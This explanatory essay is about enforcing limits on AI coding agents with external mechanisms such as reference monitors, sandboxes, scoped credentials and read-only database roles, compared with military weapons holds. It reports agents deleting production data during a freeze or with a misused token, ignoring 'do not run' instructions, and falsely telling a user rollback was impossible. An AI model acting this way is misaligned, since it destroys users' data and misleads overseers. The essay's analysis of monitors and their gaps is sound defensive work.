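# Enforcing Prohibitions on AI Agents from Outside the Model: Software Permissions, Weapon Interlocks and Military Command Networks

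## What happens when an AI agent is only told not to act?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can run commands, change files and send messages. People who use agents often want to forbid some of these actions while the rest of the work continues. One way is to write the prohibition into the text the model reads, but this works only if the model follows it. The other is hard enforcement, in which a mechanism outside the model blocks the action whatever the model produces. This mechanism might be a password the agent lacks, a program that refuses certain requests, or a physical switch.

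Armed forces have dealt with the difference between forbidding an action and preventing it for much longer than software companies have. Commanders issue standing orders not to fire and rely on crews to obey them. For nuclear weapons, governments have also installed coded locks and arming controls, which keep a weapon from working when somebody disobeys or makes a mistake. Software companies took up the question largely because of accidents. Two of the best known affected users of the coding platform Replit in 2025 and a small company called PocketOS in 2026.

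### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Replit is a web platform where people describe an application in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was testing it and posting about the test on X. Tom's Hardware, in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, quoted his complaints about unrequested changes, overwritten code and made-up data. He then declared a "code and action freeze". A code freeze is a period when nobody may change a software system, so that it stays stable while programmers check it or prepare a release.

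Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction to the agent. Drawing on his screenshots, heise reported in *Artificial intelligence* that a file of standing instructions prohibited the agent from making any change without explicit permission and required it to show each proposed change first. On the ninth day of the test, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted a live database. Tom's Hardware reported that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

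The deletion happened through a tool call. In a tool call, the model writes text in an agreed format that names a tool and what the tool should do, and an ordinary program reads the text and either carries out the request or refuses it. Here the model requested a command that altered the database, and the program ran it.

The agent could reach live data because Replit, according to heise, used one database for preview, testing and production at the time. Programmers normally keep production, the live system that users depend on, separate from development, a copy on which they try out changes. With a shared database, a mistake made while building the application also affected the live records, even during the freeze.

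When Lemkin then asked about recovering the data, the agent falsely replied that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) would not work and that no automatic backups existed. Fortune reported on 23 July 2025 that Lemkin had recovered the data by hand. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin later called the application a demo, though it held real data, and estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

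The evidence for the freeze, its wording and the order of events comes from Lemkin's posts. He backed them with screenshots but, as The Stack complained, did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence, so an outsider cannot tell how long before the deletion he announced the freeze or what he asked for in between. The deletion itself has better support. Although Replit had strong reason to deny it, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called it "unacceptable".

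Most of the headlines came from the agent's own account, which included statements that it had "panicked" on seeing an apparently empty database and had knowingly violated its directions. This account is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model asked why it did something produces a plausible continuation of the conversation, which may not match the computation that led to the command. Lemkin's question had already stated that the agent deleted everything, without permission, during a freeze. The agent had also just been wrong about the rollback, and its account described the loss of months of work when the test was only on its ninth day. The record counts come from the same account, so their precision is not a reason to trust them.

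### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

Nine months later, an agent deleted the production data of another company, PocketOS, this time with no freeze in force. PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. His account places it on Friday 24 April 2026.

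The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. A credential is a key, token or password that makes a system accept a request. By Crane's account, nobody asked the agent to delete anything. But it asked Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume, using a token from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

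Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agreed on the main points, including that no one had told the agent to delete a database. Railway's interface carried out the request because the token was valid, as it would have for a person or an automated script. The token also gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than domain management requires.

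Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations or environments, and that every token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens restricted to one workspace or one project, but conceded that this choice was not obvious when creating a token. His reply answers only part of the complaint, because a token limited to one project could still delete things within that project. Crane also reported that the backups had vanished with the volume, leaving him with a three-month-old copy, and that 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. That Saturday he rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails while rental customers were arriving to collect their cars.

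Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. The outcome supports his account. Crane announced on 27 April that the company had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), described the restoration as apparently complete. Crane had written his post before he knew this, as an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers, and Information Age, in *Gone in 9 seconds*, noted that he faced criticism himself. Abdelwahab was defending a product. The points they agree on are worth relying on. Both accept that nobody asked for the deletion, that the token was valid but had too much access, and that the interface carried out the deletion at once.

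PocketOS had given its agent instructions, and here too the agent afterwards wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken. The rule it quoted forbade destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. The agent had acted on a storage volume at a hosting company, not a git repository, so the rule did not literally cover what happened, although its evident purpose did. A human engineer would probably have gone by the purpose. When a rule exists only as text, how far it extends depends on how the model processes that text, and the rule's author learns the result only after the agent has acted.

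A clearer prohibition does not guarantee compliance either. Crane cited a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. That account is second-hand, though Crane also quoted a member of Cursor's team acknowledging a critical bug. Reports of sudden deletions have continued. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in a little over 100 seconds in late September.

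### Likelihood and possibility

Instructions fail like this because of how a language model works. The model takes in all the text it has been given, including the instruction, the user's requests and the results of earlier commands, and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software picks one piece and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. This process produces tool calls as well as English sentences.

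An instruction is one part of the model's input. "Make no changes" can make a delete command much less likely, since developers train their models to follow instructions and mostly succeed, but the model can still produce the command. The program that receives the tool call normally doesn't take the instruction into account. At Railway, the interface required a valid token and a recognised operation, and the agent's call contained both. A sentence in the agent's input about never doing anything destructive did not affect that check.

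Small probabilities also add up over long use. Suppose an agent has been told not to make a certain call but makes it anyway with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one such call in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an illustrative p of one in 10,000, that chance is about 10% after 1,000 steps and 63% after 10,000. Real steps are not independent, which probably makes the problem worse. An agent is more likely to behave unexpectedly in unusual situations, such as when a database looks empty or a credential does not fit, and mistakes in those situations often do the most harm.

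Hard enforcement changes what happens when the agent makes the call, but leaves p the same. If PocketOS's token had worked only for domain settings, the same request from the same model would have been refused, and if Replit had kept a separate development database, the same command would have damaged a copy. (Replit began separating its databases after the incident, and Railway now delays deletions for 48 hours.) Neither arrangement requires the agent to understand or respect the prohibition. But each protects only what its mechanism covers. A second token with full access, stored in another file, would have undone the benefit of restricting the first.

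Crane wrote in his post, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Crane had an interest in saying this because it shifted blame towards his suppliers, but his description of the mechanism is correct. Instructions are still useful because they reduce the number of bad requests and can express wishes that nobody has turned into a technical barrier. However, they are a poor choice as the only protection for data that must not be lost.

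### The military version of a freeze

Air defence units work under similar standing prohibitions. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.8*, a manual of air-defence techniques, sets out three weapons control statuses, which govern when anyone with a weapon that can reach an aircraft may fire. Under weapons free, the least restrictive, units may engage any target they have not positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, they may engage only targets identified as hostile. Under weapons hold, they may fire only in self-defence or when proper higher authority orders it. A commander can apply a status to particular weapons, a volume of airspace or a type of aircraft, for example by placing helicopters under weapons hold but not missiles.

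In this doctrine, "hold fire" is a separate emergency order to stop engaging one specific target. It covers even missiles already in the air, which the unit must divert or destroy if it technically can. Weapons hold is a standing condition and more closely resembles a code freeze. The crew continues to detect, identify and report aircraft, as a programmer in a freeze continues to read code and plan changes, but one kind of action is off limits until further notice. A unit that loses all communications normally keeps following the rules in force at the time, including a weapons hold, apart from changes already scheduled.

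A hold, like Lemkin's freeze, begins as a message that somebody has to follow. Under the U.S. Army's air and missile defence operations manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), commanders generally give direction through plans and orders, and documents such as the area air defence plan may establish the weapons control status. Some fire control orders act more directly on the machine. In the U.S. Army's list, "engage hold" applies only to two missile-defence systems, Patriot and THAAD, and prevents them from engaging a specified target when they are in automatic mode.

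The freeze and the hold differ in their exceptions. Lemkin's freeze had one, his own explicit permission, which matches the hold's provision for an order from higher authority. The hold also has an exception for self-defence, which is part of every weapons control status and takes precedence over the other rules of engagement when a unit is under attack. An engineer can enforce a freeze by taking away the agent's write access until a person restores it. Disconnecting an air-defence battery's launchers would enforce the hold in a similar way, but it would leave the crew unable to defend itself. The weapon therefore has to remain usable, and someone must judge on the spot whether an attack is under way. If an agent made that judgement, misreading the situation would be enough for it to release the weapon while the hold was still formally in force.

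## What makes a prohibition enforceable from outside the model?

Hard enforcement needs a mechanism that sits between an agent's request and its effect. Computer scientists worked out what such a mechanism requires long before language models existed. One of the founding studies came from the U.S. Air Force, which in the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. It worried most about users who had legitimate access to the machine and wrote programs to get at data they weren't cleared to see. An agent is similar in that it has legitimate access and writes its own commands. The comparison is useful even if the agent isn't hostile, because a barrier that stops a deliberate attack will usually stop a mistake too.

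### Checking every request

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an Air Force panel's proposal for a reference monitor, a check that every program must pass each time it tries to use data, a device or another program. The monitor uses a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. For AI agents, a monitor is software outside the model that checks each requested action against fixed rules before the action runs. During a code freeze, for example, an agent's row might have "read" but not "write" in the column for the live database.

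Anderson gave three requirements for the check. It must always run. If designers suspend it for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. The check must also be tamper-proof, since a check that users can alter protects nothing. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

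A Honeywell computer of the period failed on all three counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the operating system had to count as part of the mechanism. Together with its supporting software, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into the system. Anderson thought that even if a team of testers found no flaw, the system's security would remain unknown, because the result depends on how good the testers are.

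These requirements count against using a second language model as the monitor. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that even if a model correctly denies forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. No one can prove that a model will always enforce a rule, as engineers can for some conventional programs. A second model may still catch many bad requests, but it has some chance of failing, as the agent does, and it is far too large to meet the third requirement.

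Even a perfect reference monitor depends on things outside it. Anderson's design assumed that the system had correctly identified every user, that guards and locks protected the equipment, that communications were secure and that the hardware worked.

### Deciding what to allow

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) offers eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, four of which bear directly on agents. The principle of complete mediation extends Anderson's first requirement to every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It also makes remembered permissions suspect. If a system records at nine o'clock that an agent may write to a database, and somebody declares a freeze at ten, the recorded permission is wrong until the system updates it.

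Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The alternative is to allow everything except a list of forbidden acts. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred the first arrangement because its mistakes are noticed sooner. A user soon complains if someone forgets to permit a legitimate action, but if someone forgets to forbid a dangerous one, nobody may notice until it happens. A closely related idea is to fail closed, or refuse the action when the check itself is broken, unreachable or uncertain.

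Least privilege means giving each program and user only the access needed for the present job, which limits the damage from an accident. PocketOS's token violated this principle. The principle is hard to apply to agents because their jobs keep changing. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. Somebody has to translate each request into permissions. If a language model does this and misreads the request, the monitor will enforce the wrong permissions.

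Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can defeat the protection. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are bank deposit boxes and a defence system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people give the correct command. The benefit disappears if one party can obtain both keys, as when an agent can read the files that hold both passwords.

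Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings", and that a designer who breaks one should look carefully at what might go wrong. They did not claim that following the principles would make a system secure.

A program can also pass every check and still do damage if it has authority that the person directing it lacks. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. (Hardy called the story "nearly true" because he had changed inessential details.) Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating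 system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one a request relied on. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

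An AI agent can easily become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. It may take requests from one person, read emails and web pages written by others, and act on all of them with a company's credentials. If the system checks only whether the credentials are valid, it cannot distinguish a deletion the company wanted from one suggested by a stranger's email.

### What a monitor can and cannot guarantee

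Some rules cannot be enforced by any monitor. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has information about the program's past steps and the one it is attempting, but not about later steps. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

In the technical sense used here, a safety property is a rule that some specified bad thing never happens, whether or not it is dangerous. An example is "never delete a live record." A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, such as "eventually back up the database."

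A monitor can enforce a "never" rule because a run breaks the rule at a definite step, and the monitor can halt the program just before it. Nothing after that step could repair the violation. The monitor cannot enforce a requirement to back up the database eventually in the same way. However long a run has gone without a backup, it has not broken the requirement, because the backup might come next. No step therefore justifies halting the program, and halting it would guarantee that the backup never came.

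In symbols, let P be the set of acceptable runs, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a run σ. P is a safety property if, for every unacceptable run σ, there is some i such that σ[..i] followed by any continuation τ is also unacceptable:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ P

For a liveness property, every finite run has at least one continuation that makes it acceptable.

Schneider illustrated the limit with the example of a shop. Once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot force the seller to provide the service, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

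As Basin (2012) summarises it, the theorem also excludes rules for which the sequence of actions in a single run is not enough to determine whether the program complied. Rules about leaking information are excluded for this reason, since whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. A monitor can instead enforce a cruder rule, such as forbidding all messages after the program has read a confidential file, which prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless messages.

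A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it can't enforce all of them. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment and can't be undone. The monitor can't prevent that violation, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. If the limit were ten program steps instead, the monitor could halt the program in time.

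In practice, the software often refuses an action and lets the agent try something else, which is less drastic than halting the agent. The theorem still applies, because Schneider showed that monitors that can either halt a program or notify it of the violation can enforce the same set of rules as monitors that can only halt it.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied more powerful monitors, which can suppress a program's actions or insert their own. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them all once the series is complete and valid, much as databases handle transactions. This lets it enforce some liveness properties, including a rule that any program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor releases nothing until the program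 requests the audit, so a program that never requests it has no effect on the outside world.

This works only if the program can continue without the real result of the action the monitor holds back. In one example, a program sends an email and needs the reply to continue. The monitor must then send the message, and cannot unsend it if the program later misuses the reply. Ligatti and colleagues, who give this example, note the same difficulty with actions whose effect depends on timing. Firing a weapon is one such action, since a shot held for review may be useless by the time the monitor releases it.

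### A code freeze as a two-state machine

Schneider described monitors as simple machines that he called security automata. Each has a set of states and a list of the steps it accepts in each state. If the program attempts a step not on the list, the monitor stops it. His smallest example forbids sending messages after reading a file, and it has one state for before the read and one for after.

A code freeze also needs two states, open and frozen. Suppose that the agent can make three kinds of call (to read data, propose a change or carry out a change) and that an authorised person can start or lift the freeze.

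| Event | In the open state | In the frozen state |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads | Allow | Allow |
| Agent proposes a change | Allow | Allow |
| Agent carries out a change | Allow | Refuse |
| Authorised person starts the freeze | Move to frozen | Stay frozen |
| Authorised person lifts the freeze | Stay open | Move to open |
| Anything else | Refuse | Refuse |

One possible run is read, change, freeze, read, propose, change. The machine starts in the open state and accepts the first read and change. The freeze moves it to the frozen state, where it accepts another read and a proposal. The frozen state has no rule accepting a change, so the monitor refuses the second one, however many times the agent repeats the call.

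Schneider's file-reading machine can never return to its first state, but a freeze has to end eventually, so the event that lifts it also needs protection. If the agent could produce that event, by writing to the file that records the state or by forging a message from the owner, the freeze would again depend on the agent's cooperation.

Sorting real calls into the rows of the table is harder. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule works only if its author has identified them all. The same is true of changes to data. A tool that runs any command the agent writes can read a file with one command and delete it with the next, so the tool's name is almost no help in classifying a call. Calls from agents that operate a web browser are even harder to classify, because the monitor receives only clicks and keystrokes. Christodorescu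 and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where a purchase or a deletion is recognisable. For a database, the simplest solution is usually to remove write permission from the agent's credential. The database then refuses every change requested with that credential, whichever tool the agent used.

Freezes also tend to begin while work is under way. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that when an owner withdraws access to a file already in use, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off may cause serious disruption. The same choice arises when a freeze begins while an agent is halfway through reorganising a database. Under the rules in the table above, the freeze cuts the agent off, which could leave the data half converted unless the database can reverse incomplete work.

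When a restriction takes effect can matter as much as what it covers. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) modelled agents that read untrusted content, some of which may contain hidden instructions. He proved that a monitor prevents additional leaks if it withdraws the tools those instructions could use no later than the first time the agent reads such content, and never gives them back. The proof covers hidden instructions that each trigger a single call. If the monitor withdraws the tools later, a leak can occur before it does so.

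### Weapons hold as the same machine

An air-defence unit's weapons hold corresponds to the frozen state, with a request to fire as the call that the monitor refuses. A change of status from higher authority moves the machine to another state with looser rules. The difficulty comes from the two exceptions. For a target T, the rule under weapons hold is:

allow fire(T) only if ordered(T) or self-defence(T)

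The monitor can apply the first exception without interpreting the battle, because the order it depends on is a message. When an order to engage T arrives from proper authority, the monitor records it and then accepts a request to fire at T. The monitor does need a reliable way to confirm who sent the order and which target it covers.

Self-defence is different because it depends on whether the unit is being attacked, which no message can make true. The monitor needs another way to establish whether an approaching aircraft is attacking. If it relies on the agent, the agent can unlock the weapon by reporting an attack. A separate radar or warning sensor takes that control away from the agent, but the sensor can be wrong and may not be able to tell an attack from a close pass. A crew member can confirm the attack by pressing a switch, which keeps the judgement with a person but takes time that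 the unit may not have.

Software for office work has a milder version of this problem. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against rules the application has installed. In its main example, an agent may send a report once, to an address that the monitor gets from a designated company directory. The monitor refuses any other address the agent proposes. But moving a decision away from the agent makes the result depend on whatever source replaces it, so if someone has corrupted the directory, the monitor will apply its rule correctly and approve the wrong recipient.

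Refusal also costs more under weapons hold. An agent that cannot delete a record during a freeze leaves the record where it was, and a person can delete it the next day. A battery under attack may not survive a refusal, and by Schneider's argument no monitor can guarantee that the unit defends itself in time. It can only avoid getting in the way. (Designers of nuclear weapons face a related conflict, known as the always/never problem.)

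### Four conditions for enforcement

Schneider and Ligatti et al. worked out which rules a monitor can enforce in principle, assuming that the program can neither bypass nor corrupt the monitor. In practice, someone must also establish that this assumption holds and that people can accept the refusals. Taken together, the works discussed above suggest four conditions, though the selection and names do not come from any one source.

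The first condition is coverage. Every route to the forbidden effect, such as the loss of a live database, must go through the check, whatever command the agent uses. This condition combines Anderson's demand that the check always run with Schneider's warning about overlooked ways of sending a message. A monitor on an agent's database tool lacks coverage if the agent can also delete the disk that stores the database. Coverage is easiest to achieve close to the thing being protected, where the routes come together.

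A prohibition is recognisable if the mechanism can identify the forbidden act from information the agent cannot fabricate or alter. "No writes to this database" is recognisable because the database can distinguish writes from reads. "No harmful changes" is not, because no fixed rule separates harmful changes from useful ones. "No deletions unless the user wanted them" also fails if the only evidence of the user's wishes is the agent's own statement. When a rule fails this condition, its author can often replace it with a broader one that a machine can apply, but the broader rule will also block some legitimate work.

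The condition of separation requires that the agent cannot alter the check, its rules or its approvals. This extends Anderson's tamper-proofing to the people and files that can switch the check off. In Agenra, the agent may propose calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier enforcing this would not contain an agent able to run its own Python code inside the same process. The condition therefore holds only for agents confined to the tools provided. Separation also does not improve the quality of an approval. Agenra's monitor can verify that a reviewer approved the exact call, but not that the reviewer read it properly.

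The remaining condition, tolerable refusal, is that doing nothing is acceptably safe. These mechanisms work by refusing, and a designer can always make them stricter. In Schneider's framework, forbidding more runs never violates a safety property, even if the rule permits nothing. Likewise, Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call trivially satisfies his definition of security. Somebody therefore has to check separately that the agent can still do its job and that people can tolerate the refusals.

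A mechanism can also refuse actions in cases its designer did not anticipate. Agenra counts an attempt to send a report against the agent's limit even if the mail system then fails, because the monitor cannot verify that nothing was sent. With a limit of one, the agent cannot try again, and the report may never arrive. A person can fix that with a telephone call, but when a unit is under attack there may be no time to correct a wrong refusal, and a mechanism that fails closed could be more dangerous than one that fails open.

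## What did software makers change after the incidents, and what does each change block?

For most software companies, wrongly blocking an agent's action is an inconvenience, so they can use controls that block an agent outright. Replit announced several within days of the July 2025 deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had started automatically separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. He also said Replit was working on a planning or chat-only mode in response to complaints about the freeze, and planned to improve backups and rollbacks.

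SaaStr, Lemkin's organisation, reviewed the announcement mostly favourably. It concluded that separate databases would have prevented the loss entirely. It was less convinced by the planning mode, which would let a user keep asking questions during a freeze but wouldn't "truly enforce code freezes".

### What Replit delivered

According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, Replit first separated development and production databases for new apps, and developers had to carry changes over to production by hand. On 1 August 2025, Replit released a redesigned database pane that made the two databases easier to tell apart. Some existing apps got the new labels before the separation. In a thread on Replit's user forum, *Development Database?*, a user asked why the pane now showed only a "Development Database" when that database held live user data.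 Another user replied that Replit had so far changed only the interface and was still working on moving existing apps to two databases.

In December 2025 Replit made its new database the default for all new apps. Some older apps still shared data because forking an app (copying it to develop separately) also copied its connection details, so the original, the fork and their published versions all used one database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

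Replit released the planning mode on 5 September 2025, describing it as a way to ask questions and draw up a list of work before building. It had also given its agent access to Replit's documentation so that the agent could correctly answer questions about features such as rollback. This access should improve the agent's advice after an accident, but it doesn't block any actions.

### Separate databases

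An app on Replit finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which contains an address and a password. In the agent's sessions, Replit points this setting to the development database, while the published app has its own value that points to production. If the agent runs a delete command in an ordinary session, the command isn't blocked. It runs on the development database, and the agent receives the usual confirmation.

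Replit's documentation says the agent cannot modify the production database. For most apps, the agent can read live data through a read replica, a copy that is updated from the production database and accepts no other changes. The database server therefore rejects any write the agent sends to the replica.

Publishing the app still applies the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted columns and tables, to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a temporary copy of production, and applies them only after the user approves. But if the agent renamed a column and the user does not confirm the renaming when asked, the column's data is lost. The published app also has to write to the production database, so a bug in the agent's code can later damage live records.

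The separation covers only the two databases that Replit manages. Users can store other connections, such as one to a live database at another company, in a part of the platform called Secrets, and those connections can fall outside the separation. Replit also charges for the production database's storage and computing time, and the app may go offline briefly during publishing.

### Two kinds of planning-only mode

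A planning-only mode lets an agent read and propose changes but not make them, and there are two ways to build one. The software can add text to the model's input telling it to plan without changing anything. This is an instruction, like Lemkin's freeze, even if the user turns it on with a button. Alternatively, the software can withhold the tools or permissions needed to make changes. The model may still request a file edit, but the request fails with an error because the tool is missing or the operating system blocks it.

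Continue.dev, a coding assistant, uses the second design. Its head of developer experience, quoted in HackerNoon's *AI coding assistants learn some manners with read only mode*, said its plan mode restricts the agent to read-only tools. The mode sits between a chat mode with no tools and an agent mode with all of them.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also relies on permissions. By default, it can edit files in the project folder. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* tells users who want to plan without making changes to switch the Codex sandbox to read-only mode.

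Claude Code combines the two designs. According to Anthropic, plan mode tells the model to research and propose changes without making them, and the software also blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The block does not apply in interactive terminal sessions where bypass permissions, a setting that approves nearly every action without asking, is available. In those sessions, the user depends on the model following the instruction. This may affect many people, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

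During planning, Claude Code blocks edits by a fixed rule, but a second model normally reviews shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and blocks those it judges unsuitable. If that reviewer is unavailable or switched off, the software asks the user before running any command outside a built-in read-only list. Whether a deletion by shell command is blocked may therefore depend on the second model's judgement.

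Replit's own mode is harder to classify because Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode* describes planning as read-only, with no changes to files, but doesn't explain which component enforces this. Users can't tell from the description whether the write tools are missing or the model has only been told not to use them.

None of these products starts in its planning mode. Replit's default is Build mode, and Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode, which allows edits. The data company Snowflake gives its coding agent full access to its tools by default, including commands that change a database, according to the company's *Agent mode and Plan mode*.

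A planning mode also ends too easily to serve as a freeze. Approving a plan in Replit's *Plan mode* starts the building work immediately, and approving one in Claude Code switches the session to a mode that permits edits. A freeze that several people rely on needs a restriction that one user cannot lift by approving a plan. Replit also charges for the agent's work in Plan mode, including answers to questions.

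### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whichever command started it. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Codex's three sandbox settings as the boundary of what the operating system permits. The read-only setting allows inspection but requires explicit approval to write files or run commands. The workspace-write setting lets the agent read and write in its working folder, with the network off by default. The danger-full-access setting removes the file and network restrictions.

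When a command tries to go outside these limits, the operating system returns an ordinary error, such as "permission denied" or a failed connection. The agent receives this error as the command's result and can try something else or ask the user for an exception.

Users can adjust the limits. OpenAI lets them allow or deny network access to particular destinations, and these rules also apply to scripts and any other programs that the agent's commands start. It also lets them make chosen files unreadable, such as those containing passwords, while the agent can still edit the rest of the project. This would help in a case like PocketOS, but only if someone knows which files contain the passwords.

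A user can also switch the protection off with a Codex option that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Vaughan lists this option for use inside a container that is already isolated. OpenAI permits its own staff to use only the read-only and workspace-write settings. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

Docker sells a stronger form of isolation. Each agent runs in a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel and can reach only the project folder. All its network traffic passes through a proxy, a program outside the virtual machine that forwards or refuses each connection.

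Everything inside the sandbox remains exposed, so an agent that may edit a project can also delete its files. If an agent needs to contact a hosting company to work on a staging copy, a rule that allows the company's address may also let through a request to delete the live copy. The main drawback for users is interrupted work. With the network off, for example, the agent can't download a missing software package until someone changes the setting.

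### Scoped and short-lived credentials

People often give agents the same access rights they have themselves. Docker describes a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. An engineer asked Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to deal with a small bug in a tool that shows customers their spending. Kiro had the same operator-level access as the engineer and deleted the production environment to rebuild it. The tool was down for 13 hours in one of AWS's mainland China regions.

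Docker has a product to sell, and the *Financial Times* first reported the story from unnamed sources. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame and called the cause "user error, specifically misconfigured access controls". Even by Amazon's account, the agent had access it should not have had.

When a request uses a scoped credential, the service receiving it checks what the credential permits and returns an authorisation error for anything else. According to Abdelwahab, Railway customers can limit a project token to a single environment, such as staging. An agent using a staging token could not delete anything in production.

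The PocketOS agent found a long-lived token in a file. Railway also offers a connection through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach. The tokens expire quickly and are not left on disk. This reduces the danger from forgotten credentials, but an agent can still do damage within seconds of receiving a new one.

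Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that, because the connection offers only predefined tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". Railway's own agent also works with a specific set of tools, and it holds destructive operations for the user to review. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, July 2026), a customer reported asking the agent to install a new program beside a live application. The agent created a database for the program but connected it to the production database instead, which was then overwritten. This is a single customer's account, but Railway's automated support did not dispute the cause. The harmful step was a wrong connection setting, which is much harder to recognise as destructive than a delete command.

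Docker's proxy adds credentials to requests after the requests leave the virtual machine, so the agent never receives a key it could copy. The agent can still use the key's authority for any request that the proxy lets through, so the key also needs a narrow scope. Narrow credentials take time to set up, and a task that needs more access than expected will stop until someone grants it.

### A freeze enforced by the database

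A company can enforce a freeze through the agent's database credential with only a few commands. Suppose its live database has a table called "customers" and runs on PostgreSQL, the database program that Replit uses. Each connection to PostgreSQL logs in as a role, an account with its own permissions. Replit's sample production connection uses a role named neondb_owner. The owner of a table can delete it and restore any permission that someone has taken away from the owner, so removing the owner's write permission would not enforce the freeze.

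An administrator can instead create a separate role for the agent:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_frozen LOGIN PASSWORD '<new password>';
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO agent_frozen;
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO agent_frozen;
```

The first line creates the account. The second lets it use the schema, the named group that contains the tables, and the third lets it read them. PostgreSQL follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, denying access that hasn't been granted, so the administrator doesn't need to list the forbidden commands. The administrator then replaces the agent's old connection details and closes any sessions the agent has open under the owner role. PostgreSQL reverses any transaction still unfinished when its session closes.

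| The agent's statement | What it attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM customers` | Read every record | Works |
| `INSERT`, `UPDATE` or `DELETE` on customers | Add, alter or remove records | Error: permission denied |
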